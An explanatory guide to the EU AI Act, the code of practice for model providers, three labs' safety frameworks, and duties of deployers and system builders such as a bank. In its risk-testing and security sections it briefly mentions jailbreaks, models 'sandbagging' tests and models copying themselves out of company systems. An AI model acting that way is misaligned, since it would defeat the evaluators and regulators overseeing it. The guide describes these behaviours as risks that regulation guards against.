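Every update needs a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments sensibly or weakened them.

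### Identifying and testing for risks

The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
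- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests considering risks such as major accidents, concentration of power and damage to democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, then estimates how likely and severe it would be.

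The estimate draws on outside information, such as past incidents and forecasts, and on tests of the model. A low-effort test can make a dangerous model look safe, so testers must put in at least as much effort as a plausible attacker would. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a single word such as "moderate".

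### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The developer compares the results with its own tiers. The Code does not set the boundaries between tiers, but for the four specified risks the tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. In an example from METR's draft, a model enters a cyber tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

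The developer must add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can bypass safeguards. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It may also have to restrict access or withdraw a model that customers already use.

### Safeguards and security

Safety measures can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring prompts and answers, and limiting access to vetted users. They must hold up against people who try to defeat them, for example with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. This is harder for a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because anyone can then retrain the model.

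Security measures protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. At a minimum, the developer must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The listed measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the model's parameters. A developer can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

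A model is exempt from the chapter's security commitment if a more capable one is free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one.

### The model report

By the time a model reaches the market, the developer must give the AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report also contains all relevant evaluation results, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge the evaluation itself as well as its results.

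The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the developer can release the model on the day it submits the report. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still provide an interim version without delay, but that version only has to cover the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Customers could therefore be using a new model for three weeks before officials see its detailed test results.

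### Monitoring and updates after release

After release, the developer must look for evidence that its assessment was wrong, for example in user feedback, reports of misuse and public forums. If it runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

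The developer must update the model report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. If the cause is a planned change, such as further training or access to new tools, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before the change reaches customers.

The developer must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model.

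### When outside evaluators are required

Qualified independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks as part of the full assessment before release. The Code exempts developers from this requirement in two situations.

One exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the developer knows in detail. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model could qualify, but a new flagship rarely would, since developers usually release one because it is more capable.

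The other is when the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

Evaluators must have adequate information security and expertise in the risk, and must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer could have trouble meeting the financial condition.

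### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 gives no number of days for reporting a serious incident, but the Code sets deadlines according to the type of harm.

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
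| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The five-day limit would fit an event like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing.

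In the initial report, the developer describes what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what it is doing in response. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

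### What the public can see

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office, in confidence.

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | Summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text, except where national security law requires redactions | Summary of results and safeguards, under the same condition |
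| Incident reports | Yes; national authorities also receive them where applicable | Nothing |
| Detailed records of architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing |
| Criteria for choosing evaluators after release | No separate filing | The criteria |

Developers have a lot of discretion over publishing a summary, because they make the first judgement about whether one is "necessary". They can also leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would help people defeat the safeguards. A company that wants to build on the model has no right under the Code to see the full report.

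### Who is responsible inside the company

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of the Code's rules on internal responsibility. It concentrates on the measure that divides up responsibility, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient.

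| Responsibility | Task | Who has it in the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help manage the risks, monitor the process and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
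| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The arrangement separates the people who want to launch a model from those who check its risks. A head of product can be responsible for managing a model's risks, but someone else must monitor that work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Otherwise, a chief risk officer might have to ask the product team for chips to run a test, which would weaken the officer's position.

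The Commission's analysis compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies the EU principle of proportionality, which should help smaller developers. The Code already lets them assign oversight to a single board member instead of a committee.

### How three labs' frameworks compare

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic organise their safety documents differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of its framework under the Code, and OpenAI also uses it to comply with a Californian law on advanced AI. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements and a separate voluntary policy. Google has one main document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The versions the labs file with the AI Office may contain more than the public ones.

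| What the Code requires | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the four specified risks | All four | All four, with loss of control partly covered under "misalignment" | All four |
| Measurable tiers for each | Three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control; none published for manipulation | Capability levels in each area, some loosely defined | A tiered system |
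| Independent evaluation before release, with exceptions | "May" use outside evaluators | Involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" | Reports work with METR and the British and American government institutes |
| Clear internal responsibility | Board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight for the EU | Brief, general description | Independent trust has a role in reviewing risk reports |

The clearest gap is in OpenAI's treatment of manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks and allows other criteria only for additional risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code also requires both testing before release and monitoring afterward. OpenAI argues that monitoring is the better way to deal with influence operations, which may be true, since they depend on how people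 use the model.

OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's on outside evaluation and updates. The Code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies, while OpenAI writes only that it may use them. Its practice may be stricter than its wording. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company has brought outside experts into model testing. OpenAI also allows itself to skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code allows this only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

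OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its directors have the oversight role. The role's practical effect depends on whether the directors can stop a release that their American colleagues want, which OpenAI does not explain in the framework.

Google has a capability level for manipulation. It has also strengthened its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which brings it closer to the minimum in the Code. But when Google decides whether a risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers whether other companies offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. It reasons that if they do, its own release adds little risk, which means a lab with weak safeguards can lower the standard for everyone else. Google may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others use for similar models, whereas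 the Code bases the standard on which attackers the developer needs to stop.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the new security standard but criticises the governance section as thin. Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree, so an outsider cannot tell whether it separates the roles as the Code intends.

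Anthropic's voluntary policy would not satisfy the Code by itself, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks or manipulation. The compliance framework covers both. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the framework in December 2025, but by July 2026 it listed all four of the Code's risks.

Anthropic's commitments on outside review are more specific than the other two labs'. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But these commitments are part of the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. GovAI's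 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies would use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not follow.

### Do the labs grade themselves?

Developers largely judge the risks of their own models. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, designs most of the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually while competitors are preparing to release similar models.

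*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many companies used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The assessment dates from December 2025, before the current OpenAI and Google documents, but Google still separates "significant" from "severe" harm without a clear dividing line.

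Defenders of the Code can point to its requirement for outside evaluators. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, welcomed this requirement because independent tests bring in wider expertise and make the results more trustworthy. The AI Office also receives the full report and can ask for more samples from the tests. These checks make it harder to hide a bad result, but the developer still largely decides how much risk is too much, unless the AI Office challenges the developer's tiers.

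Companies worry instead that the rules are too demanding or too vague. Google complained about delays when it signed, and OpenAI has called for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. The chapter does use the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art" throughout, and it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. A company that copies its competitors' methods may therefore fall short, and the standard rises as the industry improves.

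The Code limits the cost of compliance by letting developers reuse earlier assessments that are still valid, cover several closely related models in one report, and do less for models that are no riskier than existing ones. Small companies can also submit less detailed reports. METR has put its draft framework in the public domain for others to adapt. Anthropic argued when it signed that the Code's frameworks build on its existing policy, so much of the work is not new for the leading labs. A company that reaches the compute threshold without a safety team would have to spend much more to comply.

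The vagueness is harder to remove. Fixed tests would be easier to follow, but a new generation of models could make them useless within months. The Commission's checklist on internal responsibility is a better approach because it lets the Commission explain and update one part of the Code at a time. A similar document on risk tiers would help more, since it would show developers what the AI Office expects and leave them less freedom to choose convenient limits.

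### Why the duties stay with the developer

The duties in Article 55, like the other model duties, apply only to the model's provider. If the Dublin firm builds its hiring tool on a systemic-risk model, or the Frankfurt bank uses a chatbot that runs on one, the lab still has to evaluate the model, secure it and file the reports, however important the customer's use is.

The lab is also the only one of the three that can do most of the work, because it has the parameters, the training records and the version without safeguards. It can correct or withdraw the model for all its customers at once. If thousands of customers each had to test the same model for its ability to help with biological weapons, they would repeat one another's work with less information, and many more people would need access to a dangerous version.

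The Code still requires the lab to consider how other companies are likely to integrate the model, including the tools they may connect to it, and to test it under similar conditions. The lab must also tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents. If the Dublin firm's tool leaks applicants' data because of the model, the lab may learn of the leak only from the firm. The firm may have its own reporting duties as the provider of a high-risk system, and a report by the lab does not replace them.

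The lab's duties can still affect its customers. If the lab decides that a risk is no longer acceptable, it may have to restrict or withdraw the model, perhaps at short notice. The Dublin firm would then need another model for its hiring tool and would have to check that the tool still works properly with it. A contract that provides for notice and, where possible, continued access would help, but the firm cannot expect the lab to keep offering a model whose risks it has found unacceptable.

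## Duties of a company that uses an AI system at work

The Frankfurt bank is a deployer because its staff use the lab's chatbot to draft letters. It does not have to keep a technical file on the model, publish a training-data summary or assess systemic risk, however many licences it buys. Its own duties are light if it only drafts letters, but they increase if it publishes what the chatbot writes or uses AI to analyse people's faces or voices or to screen job applicants.

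| What the bank does | Duty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses any AI system | Avoid the original list of prohibited practices | Yes, since 2 February 2025 |
| Uses any AI system | Not use it to make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| Uses any AI system | Support AI literacy among staff | Yes, since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
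| Makes deepfakes, or publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest | Disclose the use of AI | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Screens job applicants | Follow Article 26 | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Scores consumers' creditworthiness | Follow Article 26 and assess the impact on fundamental rights | No, from 2 December 2027 |
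| Takes decisions about people with a listed high-risk system | Explain the decision on request | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

The bank is the deployer even though its employees use the system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), staff who work under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers. The company also remains the deployer when freelancers or contractors operate a system on its behalf.

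### Ordinary office use

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI and the sale of systems for them. Much of the list has little to do with office work, but some of the bans are relevant to a bank. A bank may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so it cannot run software that checks whether call-centre staff sound irritable. It also may not use AI to exploit people's age, disability or financial hardship in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Using AI to push ruinous loans on people already in debt might break this rule.

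The newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. A system provider can breach them by selling a tool without adequate safeguards, but a deployer breaches them only by using a tool for the purpose of making such material. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the bans cover neither accidental output nor lawful use of a tool with poor safeguards. The bank therefore doesn't have to audit the chatbot's image filters before letting staff make slides with it. A staff rule forbidding the banned images would still be sensible, so that an employee who made one could not plausibly claim to be acting for the bank.

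The bank must also take measures on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Article 4 originally told providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the new text says they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The words "to their best extent" had already made the old duty weaker than a guarantee, although the law firm Cobalt describes it as a guarantee of a certain level of knowledge.

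Under the new wording, the bank has to consider what its staff already know, how they will use the system and who it will affect. A short guide to the chatbot's typical mistakes may be enough for people who draft letters, while recruiters who use a ranking tool will need more. The duty also covers others who operate AI on the bank's behalf, such as agency workers. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. A company that does nothing is still in breach, but an authority would struggle to show that a modest training programme was inadequate.

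The legislators softened Article 4 because they had evidence that the stricter duty especially burdened smaller companies. They did not soften the separate training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Publishing what the chatbot produces

The bank doesn't have to label the letters its staff draft with the chatbot, because Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI-generated or manipulated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes. The system's provider, not the bank, must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and mark its output in a form that software can detect.

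A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. One of the European Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The bank would have to label such a video even if it showed the video only to staff, because the deepfake rule, unlike the rule for text, also applies to unpublished content.

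The Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include simulated people who could plausibly exist, reasoning that invented people can mislead viewers as easily as copies of real ones. A realistic video of an invented customer praising the bank's mortgages would therefore probably count as a deepfake. This interpretation goes further than the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court could disagree. The Commission doesn't regard minor edits, such as colour correction or noise removal, as creating a deepfake.

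People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. A line in the terms of use or the provider's machine-readable mark isn't enough. If viewers are likely to join a video halfway through, the bank should repeat the disclosure later where possible. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works can carry a less intrusive notice, but an advertisement that simply demonstrates a product does not qualify.

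For text, the bank has to decide whether it is informing the public about something that merits public debate. The Commission's examples put most of its documents on one side or the other:

| Text written or altered with AI | Disclosure needed? |
|---|---|
| Letter to a customer, or advice to a single client | No |
| Article on the staff intranet | No |
| Advertisement or product description | No, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |
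| Investor information on a listed company's website | Yes, unless a person has reviewed it |
| Sustainability report that compliance staff have reviewed | No, if someone also takes editorial responsibility |

The exception for human review has two conditions. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The bank should also publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system check the text does not count as review. If an employee asks the chatbot to rewrite part of the report after the reviewer has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

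A bank should have a competent person read its investor information before publication anyway. It will therefore probably rely on the labelling exception for reviewed text for almost everything it publishes, and its main task will be to keep evidence of the review. The exception does not cover deepfakes, which need a label even if someone has checked them carefully.

Outsourcing can change who has a deployer's duties. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A company that tells the agency to clone its chief executive's voice would find it much harder to argue that it made no decision about AI.

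The bank doesn't have to go back and label deepfakes it made before the start date of 2 August 2026, but it must label text written before then if it publishes the text later and no exception applies.

Deployers can show compliance by signing the code of practice on AI-generated content. Around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. That figure includes system providers and is very small compared with the number of companies that use generative AI, but many of those companies rarely publish anything the rules cover. Deployers that do not sign have to justify their own methods, as do model providers that do not sign the Code for model providers.

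### Analysing faces and voices

Suppose the bank adds software that analyzes customers' calls to estimate how angry they are. This is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The definition does not cover guessing a customer's mood from the wording of an email.

The workplace ban does not stop the bank from analysing its customers in this way, but Article 50(3) requires it to tell them. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation, in which a system uses biometric data to assign people to groups, for example by estimating the age of visitors to a branch. The bank must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, even if it analyses recordings afterwards. It can choose the method, such as a recorded message at the start of the call or a sign at every entrance.

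The bank only has to say in the notice that the system is operating. Data protection law may also require it to explain why it uses the system and what happens to the recordings, and it can combine this explanation with the notice. A notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, so the bank could not monitor its employees' emotions even if it announced that it was doing so.

All emotion recognition systems that the Act permits are also high-risk. The call software therefore needs a notice now, and the company using it will have further duties from December 2027.

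### Screening job applicants

The bank licenses the Dublin firm's hiring tool to rank applicants, and this is the simplest case for explaining those further duties. If the bank used its general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead, it might become a provider itself and take on far more work.

The bank can't avoid the high-risk rules simply by having a recruiter make the final choice. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool as potentially high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, and there was no formal timetable for adopting it, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

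Most of the bank's duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 26* page.

| Duty | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Take technical and organisational measures to use the tool as the Dublin firm's instructions require |
| Human oversight | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Input data | Ensure that the data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose |
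| Monitoring | Watch how the tool works, on the basis of the instructions |
| Logs | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Notice to workers | Before using the tool, tell workers' representatives and the workers it will affect |
| Notice to applicants | Tell them that they are subject to the use of the tool |
| Risks and incidents | Inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use if the tool may present a risk |
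| Cooperation | Work with the authorities in any action they take on the tool |

A bank relies on the instructions to learn the tool's limits. If the Dublin firm writes that it has tested the tool only on German and English CVs, a bank that uses it on French ones departs from the instructions. If the firm writes nothing about languages, the bank may not discover the weakness until it has rejected good candidates. The bank would benefit from reading the instructions before it signs the contract.

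The bank's responsibility for data is narrower than the firm's. The bank controls the job description, the CVs it uploads and perhaps the past hiring decisions it supplies as examples. It is not responsible under Article 26 for the text the lab used to train the model, which it does not control.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough to demonstrate oversight. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a clear point at which to do so, and a record of what happened. For the bank, this would mean a recruiter who can overrule the ranking and has time to read some of the CVs near the bottom. A recruiter with 500 applications and an hour to draw up a shortlist will probably accept whatever the tool recommends.

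IAPP finds a similar gap in record-keeping. Most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but they often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The problem is worse when the supplier hosts the tool, because the six-month minimum applies only to logs under the deployer's control. If all the records are on the Dublin firm's servers, the bank may have complied and still have nothing to examine when an applicant complains. The bank can avoid this by asking for access to the logs in the contract. The Omnibus has given companies 16 more months to fix such gaps.

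A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as meeting the duty to monitor the system, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the institution should assume that it still has to report risks and incidents.

Article 26 sets different reporting duties for risks and serious incidents. If the bank has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. A serious incident can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights,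 so the bank might have to report a tool that systematically marks down women even if nobody is physically hurt.

The notices to workers and applicants are separate because they go to different people. An outside applicant needs only the applicant notice, while an employee who applies for promotion through the tool should get both. Staff representatives should also get the worker notice. Article 2(11), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows member states to give workers more protection and to encourage collective agreements that do so. In Germany, works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the Frankfurt bank may need an agreement as well as a notice.

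### Checking the tool for bias

The bank may need applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, but data protection law normally makes this information very difficult to use. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows deployers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The permission is already in force, but it doesn't oblige the bank to check for bias.

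Before using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, the bank must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit and document access, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not give other parties access to the data, so it could tell the Dublin firm that the tool ranks one group too low, but could not send the records that prove it. The firm would have to reproduce the problem with its own data.

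### Tools that were on the market before December 2027

Some deployers may be exempt from the high-risk duties for years. The exemption for older high-risk systems, described earlier for the Dublin firm, should also cover the bank, because Article 111(2) applies to operators, a term that includes deployers. If the firm first sells the tool in March 2027 and never significantly changes it, the bank could apparently start using it in 2029 without any of the duties in Article 26. The bans on prohibited practices would still apply.

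The bank cannot easily tell whether the exemption applies, because it would need to know when the firm first sold that type and model of tool and what the firm has changed since. Cobalt notes that the Omnibus does not define how large a change must be to count. For instance, replacing the GPAI model inside the tool with a newer one could alter every ranking, but it is unclear whether that would be enough. A cautious bank would prepare to comply from December 2027 and treat the exemption as a fallback.

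### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The recital on the European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives "banking or insurance entities" as examples, which could suggest that banks owe an assessment for every high-risk system. Article 27 is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to:

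- public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III;
- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks for life and health insurance.

The law firm Freshfields says the main exclusion for the first group is critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas or electricity. The recital describes public services as tasks in the public interest, in areas such as education, healthcare and housing.

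An ordinary private bank therefore does not have to carry out such an assessment for its hiring tool, but it does for a system that scores consumers who apply for loans. The credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. One of Germany's public savings banks would have to check whether it counts as a body governed by public law, because if it does, it must carry out an assessment for its hiring tool too.

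In the assessment, the bank describes where in its lending process it will use the system, for how long and how often. It uses the provider's information to identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer. It also explains how staff will oversee the system and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For example, a credit system might refuse recent immigrants because they have short credit histories, and the bank might address this by having staff review those refusals.

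The bank must notify the national authority of the results, using a questionnaire template that the AI Office has to develop. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider, but it must update anything that goes out of date. The Omnibus also reduced duplication with the impact assessment that data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. The bank can now refer to or copy the relevant parts of that assessment. It may well need a data protection assessment for the hiring tool, and Article 26 requires it to use the Dublin firm's information when preparing it.

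### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant or borrower could well qualify. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, deployers should also mention this right when they tell people about the system.

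The duty falls on the bank, which made the decision, not on the Dublin firm or the lab. The bank should be able to tell an applicant that the tool ranked them 140th out of 200, that recruiters read only the top 50 CVs, and which requirements counted most. If the tool runs on a closed model, the bank may be unable to explain why it gave that rank, for the reasons Punzi and colleagues found in their study of recruitment. The bank could ask the firm for scores on each criterion, which would at least show where the applicant scored poorly.

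It is less clear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in another chapter. An applicant rejected by a bank today could argue that the right already covers hiring tools, since Annex III lists them. The bank would probably win for now, because the article that classifies those tools as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems also supports the bank's position. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may help the applicant sooner, since it already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions.

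## When a customer becomes a provider itself

So far the Frankfurt bank has only used other companies' products. It becomes a system provider, with the duties that brings, if it builds its own AI system on the lab's model or takes over a high-risk system in one of the ways listed in Article 25. To become a model provider, it would normally have to retrain the model on a scale that few customers could afford.

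### Building an assistant on the lab's model

Suppose the bank builds an assistant into its app to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The assistant sends each question to the lab's model through the API, along with the bank's instructions and pages from its product guides. The bank offers the assistant under its own name, so it is the system provider, while the lab remains the model provider.

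Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to consult without changing its parameters. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, conclude that using RAG will generally not make a company a model provider. They find that if the system is neither high-risk nor prohibited, its provider has only transparency and AI literacy duties. The bank already has the literacy duty as a deployer, and becoming a system provider adds two transparency duties under Article 50.

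Under Article 50(1), the bank must design the assistant so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system by the time they first interact with it. The bank can omit the notice only if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The bank would be unwise to rely on that exception if the assistant has a human name and a friendly photograph. A line at the top of the chat window is enough for text, and a phone assistant can open with a spoken notice.

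Article 50(2) requires the bank to mark any text, images, audio or video the assistant generates so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as spelling checkers, are exempt, but an assistant that writes whole answers is not. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so the requirement now applies to older assistants too.

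The bank may not need its own marking method. According to recital 133, developers can build marking into the model itself, which makes compliance easier for companies that build systems on it. The bank is still responsible for meeting the duty, so it should check that the API's output is marked and that its own software doesn't remove the mark. Converting an image to another format, for example, can delete a mark stored in the file's metadata.

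The code of practice on AI-generated content has a section for system providers as well as one for deployers. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50. A lab's signature covers only its own systems, so the bank would have to sign separately or justify its own methods.

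If the assistant can make images, the bank must also consider the new bans on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. As a provider, it could breach them by offering a system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images without significant technical changes to it. A mortgage assistant doesn't need to generate images, so the simplest precaution is to switch that function off.

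### When the bank's own system is high-risk

If the bank builds its own applicant-ranking tool on the lab's API, the tool will be high-risk even if only the bank's recruiters use it. From 2 December 2027 the bank will have roughly the same duties as the Dublin firm that sells such a tool.

| Duty | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Technical file (Annex IV) | Describe the tool's purpose, design, data, test results, limitations and human oversight |
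| Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the tool's life |
| Data quality | Check the data it uses to train or test the tool for gaps and bias |
| Design | Build in logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Quality management | Set out its procedures and responsibilities in writing |
| Conformity assessment | Check the tool against the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark |
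| Registration | Enter itself and the tool in an EU database |
| Follow-up | Monitor the tool, correct faults and report serious incidents |

The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the bank doesn't need independent approval before recruiters use its ranking tool. Some biometric systems do need an assessment by an outside body. The bank must keep the technical file for 10 years so that an authority can later check whether its assessment was justified.

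A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law also counts as meeting most of the quality management duty. This exception does not cover risk management, monitoring after launch or incident reporting.

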